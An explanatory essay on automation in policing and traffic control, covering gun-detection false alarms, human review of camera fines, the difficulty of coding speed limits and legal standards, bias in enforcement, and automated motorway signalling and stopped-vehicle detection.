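# Automated policing and traffic management: where automation ends and human judgement begins

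## From sensor to sanction: the steps that can be automated

Automated policing is the use of sensors and software for work that police officers and traffic officials once did themselves: noticing an offence, working out who committed it, calling for a response and, for some offences, imposing the penalty. The most familiar tools are cameras that photograph cars running red lights or speeding. Newer ones include microphones that pick up gunfire, software that searches video for weapons or fights, and drones that fly to emergency calls. Road authorities use related technology to time traffic signals. Few of these systems run entirely without people, and the steps people still handle vary a good deal between systems.

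For a speeding fine, a roadside camera records a car above the limit, software reads the number plate and finds the registered owner in a database, and a printed fine arrives by post. A gun alert can begin with a similar camera. On 20 October 2025, outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, gun-detection software allegedly mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a firearm. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the alert had been cancelled before the officers arrived.

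In both cases a machine turned a picture into a message. The message about the car led to a letter, which the recipient has to appeal if it is wrong, while the message about the gun led to armed police standing over teenagers. Better image recognition might have prevented the Kenwood mistake, but the same sort of mistake is a nuisance on a road and a danger outside a school because of what happens after the message is sent.

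### Three stages and seven steps

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), by a law professor and three academics at the US Military Academy, gives a definition wide enough for both cases. It counts as automated law enforcement any computer-based system that takes input from unattended sensors, uses an algorithm to determine that a crime has happened or is about to happen, and then responds, for instance by warning the person or informing the police. The paper adds that such systems will also be able to impose punishment, but a system that only informs the police still meets the definition.

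They divide the process into surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance covers detection, up to the determination that a crime may have occurred. Analysis covers identifying the suspect, deciding guilt or innocence, including at any trial, and sentencing. Action carries out the sentence, from delivering a ticket to running a prison. Their worked example is the red-light camera. In the surveillance stage, sensors trigger the camera when a car enters the junction after the light has changed, often with a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. In the analysis stage, software looks up the plate and finds the owner's address. In the action stage, a machine prints the ticket and mails it.

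These stages fit traffic fines well but fit the Kenwood stop rather badly. Nobody had determined anyone's guilt when the officers arrived, and drawing a gun on a teenager is not a criminal sentence. Strictly, the stop belongs to the analysis stage, which includes human investigation and questioning. But that stage covers everything from a database lookup to a jury verdict, so it is too broad to show where the danger lay.

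Splitting the stages more finely gives seven steps:

1. Sensing: an instrument records something physical, such as a speed, an image or a sound.
2. Classifying: software assigns the recording to a category, such as "over the limit" or "firearm".
3. Alerting: a message goes out that a specified event has probably happened at a given place and time.
4. Verifying: someone or something checks the alert against other evidence before anyone acts on it.
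5. Dispatching: someone decides to send officers or equipment, and with what priority.
6. Encounter: officers meet whoever is there.
7. Sanction: an authority imposes a penalty.

The table shows who or what acts at each step. The speed-camera column is a generalisation from the traffic cameras that Hartzog and colleagues describe. The gun-detector column draws on two American companies: Omnilert, whose software Baltimore County's schools use, and ZeroEyes, whose procedure appears in KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*. The gunshot column gives the usual arrangement for ShotSpotter, the best-known American gunshot-detection system.

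| Step | Speed camera | Gunshot detection | Camera-based gun detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Speed sensor and camera | Microphones across a neighbourhood | Security cameras already on site |
| Classifying | Software compares the speed with the limit and reads the plate | Software locates the sound and separates likely gunfire from other bangs | Software searches the video for objects that resemble firearms |
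| Alerting | Software opens a case | Software alerts company staff, who decide whether to pass it to police | Software alerts company staff, who decide whether to pass it to the school, the police or both |
| Verifying | An officer or clerk checks the photographs, in some schemes only cursorily | Company staff listen to the recording | Company staff look at the image; school staff can check on the spot |
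| Dispatching | Nobody: no one travels | Police dispatchers | School officials, police dispatchers or both |
| Encounter | None | Police officers | Police officers or school security staff |
| Sanction | Software prints and posts the fine; a person hears any appeal | Prosecutors and courts | Prosecutors and courts |

A speed camera does not send officers out or bring them face to face with anyone. Its errors do comparatively little harm more for that reason than because the camera is any better than other systems. Hartzog and colleagues considered failures of traffic cameras "annoying to the innocent victim, but not catastrophic", referring to systems that can impose nothing worse than a minor civil penalty. For the systems in the table's two gun columns, automation ends before the step at which somebody can get hurt.

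The companies in the gun-detector column also differ in who decides to involve the police. At ZeroEyes, staff in its operations centre decide whether the image shows a threat and, if it does, notify law enforcement and the school's leadership. Omnilert's staff pass an alert to school security, and school officials decide whether to involve the police, although the system can also notify designated officers. The decision that sends armed people to a school may therefore follow from the judgement of someone in another state who has only the image, or it may rest with a principal who can go and look.

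Reviewing the same picture is also weak verification. If a bag of crisps looks like a pistol in one frame, a second reviewer of that frame starts from the same misleading evidence. A different camera angle or a phone call to a teacher would provide separate evidence.

Readers can infer almost nothing from a count of alerts about how many people met a police officer, let alone how many had committed a crime. A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV that the company had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients nationwide so far that calendar year. The company said that more than 160 of them, or about one in 25, led to police apprehensions, and that an apprehension does not necessarily mean an arrest. These are the vendor's own figures, and they do not give the share of alerts that were true, since an alert may correctly identify a gun without anyone being apprehended.

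Automating a step does not always mean taking it away from a person. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) defines automation as reducing or eliminating the human role in a process through computers and algorithms. That definition fits the posted fine, which replaces an officer holding a radar gun, but it fits gun detection less well. In CBS News' *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns*, the security director of a Colorado school district explained that the district had nobody to watch its cameras around the clock. There was therefore no human role to reduce at the classifying step, and the software creates new alerts that people further along the chain have to deal with.

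### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from the debate about weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by human involvement. A robot with a human in the loop can use force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A robot with the human out of the loop selects targets and uses force without human input. These categories apply directly to policing: a person must approve each action, a person can stop it, or no person is involved before it takes effect.

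Engineers have a finer scale than these three categories. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published it in 2000, and *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) sets it out. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts on its own. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7, at least until the action has taken effect.

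Parasuraman and his co-authors also separated four functions that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. The level of automation can vary across the four, and in police systems it generally does.

Hartzog and colleagues describe the journalist Cyrus Farivar's visit to Steve Silva, the police officer who approved red-light tickets in Modesto, California. The cameras and the vendor's software found the violations and assembled the files without him, usually for about 40 cars each morning. Silva checked the photographs and compared the driver's face with motor-vehicle records before any ticket went out, which took him a few hours a day. He rejected about 20 per cent, for reasons such as a blurred picture or a large vehicle blocking the view of the line. Sensing and classifying were fully automatic, while the decision to fine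 was at level 5. If the city removed Silva and changed nothing else, the system would issue fines at level 7 or above, and roughly eight more of them a day.

By contrast, Iowa City's council drafted an ordinance that put a person back at the first step of enforcement. It barred using automatic traffic surveillance to enforce the traffic laws it covered unless an officer or parking attendant was at the scene, witnessed the event and personally issued the ticket.

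Gun detection systems are automated even more unevenly. Software alone examines the video, company staff must approve an alert before it is sent out, and officers make every decision in the encounter themselves (level 1). The labels "AI policing" and "human-controlled" are therefore each accurate for only some of the steps.

The ten levels are of limited use as a guide because they form a single scale, on which more automation appears to mean less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats the two as separate dimensions and proposes that designers seek high levels of both. Silva's desk looks like a modest example, because the machine did all the monitoring and he could still throw out any ticket.

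A more serious doubt is whether the scale can predict how well a reviewer at a given level will perform. Gawron cites an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) in which, when automation failed, people who had been working manually gave the most correct responses and people under full automation the fewest. But Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, found that models based on levels of automation had been of little use in predicting performance. The operators in those studies ran industrial processes rather than reviewing police alerts, so the finding may not carry over exactly. It is still a good reason to use the scale to describe who does what, and to look elsewhere for evidence on whether the arrangement works.

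The loop categories also have a weakness, because they record a person's formal position rather than what the person does. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar point about civilian systems. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes while accepting whatever the system recommends. One of its examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This does not prove that they deferred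 to it, because the officers and the tool may both have been right. Still, the EDPS sensibly advises organisations to presume that a process is automated, and to supervise it accordingly, where operators rely heavily on recommendations.

Automating one step also changes the work at the next. Hartzog and colleagues point out that cheap surveillance produces far more material to analyse, which creates pressure to automate the analysis. The automated analysis then detects more violations than people can act on. In their earlier experiment, continuous sampling of a typical driver's speed on a one-hour commute could have produced more than 500 tickets, on a route where at most two police cars were on duty. Silva needed a few hours for 40 cases. No department could hire enough people to do his job for a city of drivers monitored in that way, so automating the sensing would in practice mean that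 nobody verified the result. Hartzog and colleagues conclude that some inefficiency is worth keeping.

### Whether the machine is right, whether the rule fits, whether the response is proportionate

People arguing about these systems tend to focus on accuracy, which is only one of the things a person subject to them might reasonably want to know about.

Whether a detection system is right is a question of fact. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, ZeroEyes' software flagged a clarinet as a gun, and the school went into lockdown. According to Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, the company's human analysts are supposed to confirm an alert before it goes out, and this check apparently failed too. A system can also miss a real gun. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old in the cafeteria while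 Omnilert's system was running. The company confirmed for Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that the gun was never visible to the cameras running the detection software, so the failure was in sensing and better classification would not have helped.

A machine can get the facts right and still apply a rule that does not fit the case. A camera may correctly record a car travelling well over the limit when the driver is taking someone to hospital. Hartzog and colleagues note that many crimes allow a defence of necessity for such situations, but a speed sensor collects no evidence of necessity. They also imagine a robotic car that crawls along a motorway at 15 miles per hour because it correctly reads an electronic construction-zone sign that a repair crew forgot to take down. Similarly, a gun-detection system may correctly identify a pistol drawn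 by a plain-clothes officer, but an alert about an attacker would still be a mistake.

A mismatch of this sort affects more people when a machine applies the rule. Adensamer and Klausner distinguish the "retail bias" of an individual official from the "wholesale bias" of a system that every official must use. A biased caseworker who handles twelve cases a day reaches about 3,000 people in a working year. The same bias in software used by ten caseworkers at each of thirty offices reaches up to 900,000. Their example concerns bias, but the same arithmetic applies to a badly drawn rule. A wrong speed limit in a camera's settings produces faulty tickets until somebody notices, whereas an officer who misunderstands the limit affects only one shift's tickets.

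A response can be disproportionate even when every earlier step has gone right. If each of those 500 tickets was accurate and the driver had no excuse for any of them, 500 fines for an hour's commute would still be absurd. With guns, the problem can arise both in dispatching officers and in the encounter itself. A true report of a weapon does not settle how many officers should go, how fast, or whether they should arrive with their own weapons drawn. At Kenwood, if the complaint is accurate, the machine misidentified the object, and the people who responded acted on the alert after that error had been corrected.

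In a checklist published in May, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where an automated decision puts people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements where the risk is low. By that standard, a quick look at a photograph may be enough for a parking fine, but it is a weak safeguard for an alert that can bring armed officers to a school.

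A more accurate gun detector is better at establishing whether someone has a gun, but it does not help decide whether an offence was excusable or what response is justified. Test footage can show how often the software mistakes a clarinet for a rifle, but not whether a driver had a good reason to speed, which depends on facts the sensor never recorded. Nor can it show how much force a possible gun justifies, because that is a judgement about the risk to everyone present, including the suspect.

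## Which laws a machine can apply

A 50 km/h speed limit is a rule, because it fixes in advance which fact matters and what follows from it. "Disorderly conduct" and "reasonable force", which an officer must judge when someone may have a gun, are standards. A standard names a value or purpose and leaves an official to decide in each case which facts count and how much. An officer called to a noisy street party might consider the hour, the mood of the crowd and whether anyone nearby is frightened, and no list written beforehand would cover every party.

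The usual advice is to automate rules and leave standards to people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for AI agents, attributes a version of this advice to Australian commentators. In their view, a law is easy to turn into software only if it spells out exactly what to do, and a person should decide wherever it calls for judgement. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) summarises a more careful version by the legal scholar Harry Surden. He places laws on a spectrum and argues that software can model an area of law where officials have so little leeway that the outcome is predictable. Personal income tax is the standard example.

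A plainly worded law can still be hard to apply predictably. Legal theorists have argued about an imaginary rule, "no vehicles in the park", since H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated it in 1958. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) discusses a familiar puzzle, a truck that serves as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it poses none of the risk that the rule exists to prevent. A speed limit avoids arguments about what counts as a vehicle, because the law bases the penalty on a speed that an instrument can measure.

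### Why traffic offences came first

For many crimes the prosecution must prove what the accused intended or knew, which no roadside sensor records, so a measurable number is not enough on its own. Speeding is usually a strict liability offence, so a driver who missed the sign is as liable as one who ignored it. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, explains that strict liability requires only that the person did the act voluntarily.

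Many camera schemes avoid the question of who was driving by holding the vehicle's owner liable. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney write in Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* that the law in such schemes presumes the owner guilty unless he or she names the driver. Steve Silva, the officer who checked Modesto's red-light photographs, would not have needed to compare faces under such a scheme.

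Both doctrines are decisions to do without a fact that would be hard to establish, rather than technical achievements. One drawback is that an owner who lent the car to a cousin now has to identify the driver. Another is that the same sensor is much less useful for a related offence such as reckless driving. Speed does not necessarily amount to recklessness, so somebody still has to judge the road, the traffic and the driver.

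### One speed limit, fifty-two programs

The speed limit should be one of the easiest laws for a machine to apply. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in a 2013 paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They took the speed record of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, compiled a matching file of speed limits and gave both to 52 programmers. Each programmer worked separately to write software that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

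According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy and had two weeks to write their programs. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Another group received a detailed written specification, checked by both a computer scientist and a lawyer, and an oral briefing on it.

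The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. They all used the same speeds and limits, so the differences came entirely from the programmers' choices and, presumably, occasional bugs.

For example, suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the sensor reads a vehicle's speed once a second: 48, 51, 52, 51, 50, 49, 51, 53, 58, 57, 52, 49.

| How the program counts | Readings that trigger a ticket | Tickets |
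|---|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above 50 | Seconds 2 to 4 and 7 to 11 | 8 |
| One ticket for each continuous episode above 50 | Seconds 2 to 4; seconds 7 to 11 | 2 |
| One ticket for each continuous episode above 55, a tolerance of 5 km/h | Seconds 9 and 10 | 1 |

A tolerance of 10 km/h would bring the total to zero. Counting every reading also makes the number of offences depend on the hardware, since a sensor that took ten readings a second would produce about 80 tickets for the same driving. Counting episodes avoids this problem, but a driver who wavers between 49 and 51 gets a new ticket each time they go over the limit, while one who holds a steady 90 for an hour gets only one.

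All of these programs are consistent with the law. A statute that forbids driving above 50 may not define how long one offence lasts, because the question doesn't arise when an officer takes a radar reading and stops the car. Other numerical laws have similar gaps. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), which draws examples from European traffic regulations, warns that numerical provisions can easily have bizarre implications, some of which could go unnoticed even if legislators wrote in something close to code.

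The experiment is limited evidence. The students had no legal training, and a fixed roadside camera typically measures each passing car once, so its operators rarely have to decide where one offence stops and the next begins. That problem arises with continuous tracking through a car's own computer or a phone. The question of how much speeding to tolerate, though, arises with any device. According to Ars Technica, most American officers allow 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. On the Prius's commute, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance penalised a driver who was trying to comply. Practical Ethics takes this as a reason for a buffer zone, and suggests that people may sometimes want "strict-ish" liability.

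Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a back door for herself. The researchers also warned against outsourcing the coding of law to third parties. Details that look minor can change the outcome enormously, so someone with the authority to make rules should settle them.

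Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large public agencies in which the officials who once used their discretion on individual clients had disappeared, leaving system analysts and software designers as the key actors. In a later chapter, Zouridis and colleagues list agencies that collect traffic fines among the examples, alongside tax and social-security departments. On this account, discretion remains after automation but moves to the people who design the system. Where a police officer used to decide case by case whether to overlook a driver doing 53 in a 50 zone, a designer now decides once for all drivers, perhaps without noticing that it is a legal decision.

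Adding lawyers to a team that turns law into software does not obviously help. Escher and colleagues asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into software that advises the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not recognise the errors. The excerpt mixed clear and vague provisions, so it was harder to code than a speed limit, but errors that make the law stricter are still worrying if software is used to punish people.

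Lawyers may not catch such mistakes afterwards either. *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for legal texts and reports a trial with French lawyers who had taken a two-hour course in it. Seven of them said they could certify that a piece of code matched the law exactly, and two of those seven spotted a bug that the researchers had planted. The researchers called this "very encouraging", and the lawyers were reading American tax law, which they had little reason to know. Still, it would be alarming if five out of seven lawyers missed a bug in software that fines people.

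Major League Baseball had the money and time that the students lacked, and a specific rule to automate. An umpire must call a strike if the ball crosses home plate between a point just below the batter's kneecap and the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how the league still needed seven years to automate the call. The system it tried in the major league in 2025 enforced a different strike zone from the one in the rulebook. This was partly because the rulebook had always made the umpire the final judge, so the zone that players knew combined the written definition with umpires' habits.

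The league also had to decide how much to automate. In its 2024 survey, only 8 per cent of players and coaches wanted the machine to make every call. More than half preferred to have the umpire make each call and the machine decide any challenge from a team. Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. For example, if a sign reads 50 but the camera ignores anything below 56, drivers learn to obey a limit of 55.

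### The case for keeping enforcement inefficient

Hartzog and colleagues argue for preserving some inefficiency in enforcement. They think better specifications would not be enough, because even a perfectly specified speed limit changes in character once a machine catches every breach.

1. Detecting, investigating and punishing offences by hand takes time and money, so the police deal with only a fraction of them and concentrate on those that matter most.
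2. Legislators wrote existing laws on the likely assumption that enforcement would stay expensive and officials would sometimes be lenient.
3. A program's designers must decide in advance how it will respond to every situation, and they cannot foresee them all.
4. Automation makes each extra case almost free and treats identical inputs identically, so it removes both the scarcity and the leniency.
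5. Whoever automates one stage of enforcement should therefore preserve inefficiency and human judgement at another, generally in proportion.

In practice, human judgement mostly comes in after the machine has acted. If cameras watch for offences, a person reviews what they flag. If software decides who is guilty, a person reviews the decision, and if it also imposes the penalty, a person hears the appeal. The law can also limit the use of a capable technology, for example by requiring the police to get authorisation before they tap a phone.

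The argument depends most on the premise that legislators expected patchy enforcement, which is also its least supported premise. Hartzog made the same claim in an interview that appears in Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014), but neither the interview nor the article offers evidence of what particular legislatures expected. If they did expect patchy enforcement, they could now rewrite the law to set a tolerance, limit a driver to one ticket per journey and cut the fine to reflect the higher chance of being caught. The requirement of proportion is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how many hours of human review balance a camera that runs continuously.

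In one respect a camera treats a driver rushing someone to hospital better than an officer would, since it does not pull him over and delay him by five minutes. But he may still be fined. If the city has preserved inefficiency by ticketing one speeder in four at random, he has a 75 per cent chance of escaping the fine, which is no better than the chance given to a man racing his friends. A reviewer like Silva, who sees only the photographs, would not help him much either. He needs to be able to submit evidence, such as the hospital's records, to a person who will judge his case and has the power to cancel the fine.

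The argument is harder to defend when an unpunished speeder kills someone. Hot Air brings up the one-in-four scheme and then the question of what anyone could tell the family of a person killed by a speeder the program had let off. A police chief with two cars to cover a long road can at least say that the officers were elsewhere, but a city that recorded the speeding and discarded the record at random does not have that excuse.

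A published tolerance is easier to defend to that family because it applies to everyone and can be set according to the danger. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, says in its guidelines that keeping traffic within 5 to 10 mph of the limit can reduce serious crashes, with greater benefits from targeting the worst speeders. A camera that never fines a driver at 53 mph and always fines one at 80 fits that evidence quite well.

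Hartzog and colleagues are wary of this solution and suggest that preserving inefficiency might avoid having to set "principles of forgiveness in stone". That seems right for the hospital driver, since no list of excuses would be complete, but it seems wrong for ordinary speeding, because forgiveness without principles is what critics of police discretion object to.

### The case for taking discretion away

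An officer who is free to overlook an offence can do so for some people and not for others. Elizabeth Joh made this argument in "Discretionless Policing" (2007), which Hartzog and colleagues quote at length. She wrote that police are not the only people who stereotype, but that their authority makes it especially dangerous. Drivers whom officers stop because of their race lose more than time, and thousands of such stops alienate whole communities.

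Joh also pointed to the pretextual stop, in which an officer uses a minor traffic offence as an excuse to look for evidence of an unrelated crime. A camera cannot look into the back seat or ask to search the boot. If cameras replaced traffic stops, she argued, policing could change drastically. It would also be safer for drivers and officers, because no officer would have to stand at a car window at night. NHTSA lists officers' safety among the advantages of automated speed enforcement.

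Slow Boring, a newsletter of political commentary, argues that the more automated a process is, the less it discriminates. Its evidence is that Black-owned businesses did better with algorithmic lenders than with traditional banks in the American government's pandemic loan programme for small firms. This is suggestive, but a lender choosing customers and a police force choosing drivers to stop have rather different reasons to discriminate.

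*Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared the people using particular streets in Chicago with those ticketed by speed cameras and those stopped by police. The researchers estimated the race of road users from about 46 million trips recorded by mobile phones, using the census area linked to each phone. NBC Chicago reported that on a street where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 70 per cent of police stops and 54 per cent of camera tickets.

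The researchers report in their abstract that Black drivers were also more likely to get camera tickets, whatever the proportion of white drivers on the road. "Unbiased" is therefore too strong a word in the headline of their popular account in the Chicago Defender, *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*. The benchmark is also the people who use a street rather than those who speed on it, and a census area is a rough guide to any one driver's race. But those weaknesses affect the figures for both cameras and officers, and it is hard to see how they could explain all of a gap that size.

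Joh's larger prediction depends on whether cameras replace stops, which the Chicago comparison cannot show. In its guidelines, NHTSA calls automated enforcement a supplement to traditional policing, not a replacement. A city that follows the guidelines and keeps its traffic patrols gets fairer speeding tickets on some roads, but its officers remain as free as before to stop a driver over a broken tail light. To get the benefit Joh described, the city has to make fewer stops.

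A less drastic option is to keep officers on the road but change which stops they make. *Re-prioritizing traffic stops to reduce motor vehicle crash outcomes and racial disparities* evaluates an intervention of this kind. Hartzog and colleagues accept that removing discretion has advantages in some areas, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Both sides could agree to let cameras identify speeding cars, provided that a person can hear drivers' explanations.

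### One officer's bias and one program's flaw

Replacing officers with software exchanges the bias of individual officers, which Adensamer and Klausner call "retail" bias, for the risk of "wholesale" bias built into the software. Wholesale bias affects more people and is harder to notice.

Police records show differences between officers. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* uses state patrol records from Arizona, Colorado and Texas. Nine per cent of drivers stopped more than once had their race recorded inconsistently, most often as Hispanic at one stop and white at another. Officers were more likely to record the same driver as Hispanic in a county with a larger Hispanic population. More than 54,000 drivers had records that varied in that way, so researchers can compare how often the police searched the same person under each description.

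Comparing tickets from a faulty program doesn't reveal the fault, because they are all consistent with one another. Colorado's benefits system included a question asking food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no law or supporting guidance. Escher and colleagues cite this as a case of a rule introduced by the software. A single caseworker who asked that question would have stood out in the office. Detecting a flaw in a shared program requires outside evidence, such as the phone data Xu and colleagues used.

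Where a city enforces its speed limits can make automated enforcement unfair even if the software works correctly. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* found that, in ten American cities, areas with 10 per cent of the residents contained between 56 and 76 per cent of the speeding stops. Small changes in where police enforce the limit can therefore create large racial and ethnic disparities, although these did not always disadvantage the same group in the cities studied. Officers made these stops, but the same reasoning applies to cameras. If a city put most of its cameras in one neighbourhood, it could fine residents there far more often than equally fast drivers elsewhere, even if every camera was accurate and used the same threshold.

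A flaw that an automated system applies to everyone is at least easier to correct. A city can fix a bad threshold in an afternoon and use the stored records to refund the fines, while changing the habits of a thousand officers takes years and may not work. Removing discretion seems worthwhile if someone independent regularly compares the tickets with the traffic, but not if the only people checking the system are those who set it up.

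### Whether language models can apply standards

Unlike the machines discussed so far, a large language model does not need a programmer to spell out what it should do. It generates text from patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing. Given a statute, some earlier judgments and an officer's report, it will produce a reasoned answer on whether somebody's conduct was disorderly. The old advice is therefore out of date if it means that a machine cannot produce an answer under a standard. The experiments with the 52 programmers and the fifteen bankruptcy teams tested people translating law into programs, so they do not show what a language model can do.

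Some legal scholars expect such systems to change the form of law. Schneier and Penney discuss "microdirectives", a term from Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett for computer-generated instructions that tell one person what the law requires in one situation. For example, a duty to drive with reasonable care might become an instruction to one driver to do 43 km/h on a particular wet road on a particular night. The standard would in effect become a rule that applied once. Schneier and Penney fear that such a body of law would grow too large for anyone to read, and that defendants could not realistically challenge the machine's interpretation of it.

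Testing whether a model applies a standard well is harder than testing whether a program applies a speed limit, because there is no correct reading to check against. Agreement with judges in past cases would be some evidence. But in a decided case, people have already chosen and written down the facts, which is a large part of applying a standard. A more demanding test would start from raw recordings and check whether the answer changed when irrelevant details did, such as the name of the neighbourhood. It would also compare several models and several wordings of the instructions, as the 52-programmer experiment compared programs.

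A model that passed would still have only the recorded facts. Whether force was reasonable depends partly on what else the officer could have done, such as stepping back or waiting for a colleague, and a camera on the officer's chest may show little of that. When a legislature writes "reasonable" where it could have written a number, it leaves the decision to an official who can be made to explain it. Being more consistent does not automatically give a machine the authority to make that decision. As of late 2026, the architecture in *Law at the Speed of AI* still keeps this division. Software checks an AI agent's acts against the rules that exist as code, and refers to the rest of the law, including court decisions, without trying to restate it in code.

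Language models look most promising in a limited role. One could read the hospital driver's letter and discharge papers, which a speed camera cannot, and recommend cancelling his fine. If the model could only cancel fines, and a person decided every case it did not cancel, its mistakes would cost the city some revenue and let off a few speeders who write persuasive letters. Mistakes would be more serious if the same model decided whether a man shouting in the street was being disorderly, because he could be wrongly arrested.

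## Traffic control and traffic fines: what already runs without a person

Road authorities use automation both to control traffic and to enforce traffic law. Traffic control changes what every driver on a road sees, such as a green light or a lower speed limit, while enforcement accuses one driver of an offence. If a computer gives a side street ten seconds of green that it didn't need, traffic on the main road waits a little longer and the next cycle corrects the error. But a driver wrongly accused of speeding may pay a fine and carry penalty points for years, and nothing corrects the mistake until somebody discovers it.

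This largely explains why traffic signals change without anyone's approval, while many camera schemes still have a person look at the photograph. But changing a signal back does not undo a crash it has caused. And when a motorway radar misses a broken-down car, nobody is wrongly accused, but the people in the car could be hit by a lorry.

### Signals that set themselves

Ordinary traffic lights follow a timetable. An engineer surveys the junction and chooses timings for the morning, the evening and the night, and the lights repeat them whether or not the expected traffic turns up. Adaptive lights respond to current traffic. Wire loops under the road, or radar or cameras above it, detect approaching vehicles, and software estimates the queue on each arm of the junction. The software can change the length of the cycle and the share of green time each arm gets. It can also adjust the delay between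 one junction's green and the next one's, so that a group of cars can pass through several junctions without stopping.

Suppose a cycle lasts 90 seconds, with 50 seconds of green for the main road, 30 for a side street and 10 for the changeovers. If the side street's queue is not clearing and the last part of the main road's green is unused, the software might move four seconds of green from the main road to the side street, then measure again. A city may have hundreds of junctions where such changes happen all day. No operator could approve each change, and one who tried would add little. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is level 7 or above, where the computer acts on its own.

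People still decide what the software should optimise and what it cannot change. Engineers set the minimum time pedestrians get to cross, and separate safety circuits prevent conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time. People also decide whether a bus with sixty passengers counts for more than a car with one, and how long pedestrians should wait for either. Like the tolerance on a speed camera, these are policy choices, though they can look like technical settings.

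On England's motorways, software also sets speed limits. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the motorways and major A-roads, uses a system called MIDAS (motorway incident detection and automatic signalling). Roadside equipment measures the traffic. When vehicles slow down or bunch up, the software lowers the limit on electronic signs further back, so that drivers are already slowing when they reach the queue. It raises the limit again when the traffic clears.

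The limits on these signs are mandatory, so a traffic-control system changes the legal speed limit on a stretch of road for a few minutes at a time. Any camera that enforces the limit must always use the one currently in force, but for years some cameras in England sometimes used the wrong one.

Automatic control also depends on working equipment. Motorways with no permanent hard shoulder had 280 power or system outages in 2025, of which 207 were power cuts, according to the *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) by the Office of Rail and Road, the regulator that monitors National Highways. The electricity company does not have to warn National Highways of a planned cut to an unmetered supply. National Highways has been installing meters partly for this reason, and the share of power outages that were planned rose from 29 to 44 per cent in a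 year.

### Finding a stopped vehicle

A car that breaks down on a motorway without a hard shoulder may stop in a lane where traffic is moving at 70 miles per hour. National Highways uses radar to detect such vehicles and alert an operator in a regional control room. The operator can check the radar alert against the roadside cameras, lower the speed limit and close the lane by displaying a red X above it.

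National Highways tests the system by reviewing 24 hours of camera footage from each scheme, a stretch of motorway with its own radar installation. Staff check whether the radar system detected each vehicle that stopped in the footage, and whether each radar alert matches a stopped vehicle. The tests happen afterwards, so they do not affect how operators respond on the day.

The Office of Rail and Road reports these national results for 2025, when National Highways tested all 25 schemes:

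| Measure | Target | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles that the system detected | At least 80% | 85% |
| Alerts with no stopped vehicle | Under 15% | 5% |
| Average time from stopping to alert | 20 seconds or less | 16.2 seconds |

The system met all three targets, but the averages make its performance look slightly better than it was. The footage showed 926 stopped vehicles, of which the radar system detected 786 and missed 140. It made 88 per cent of those detections within 20 seconds, so it found about three-quarters of all stopped vehicles in that time. A car at 70 miles per hour covers roughly 500 metres in the 16.2 seconds before the operator's work begins.

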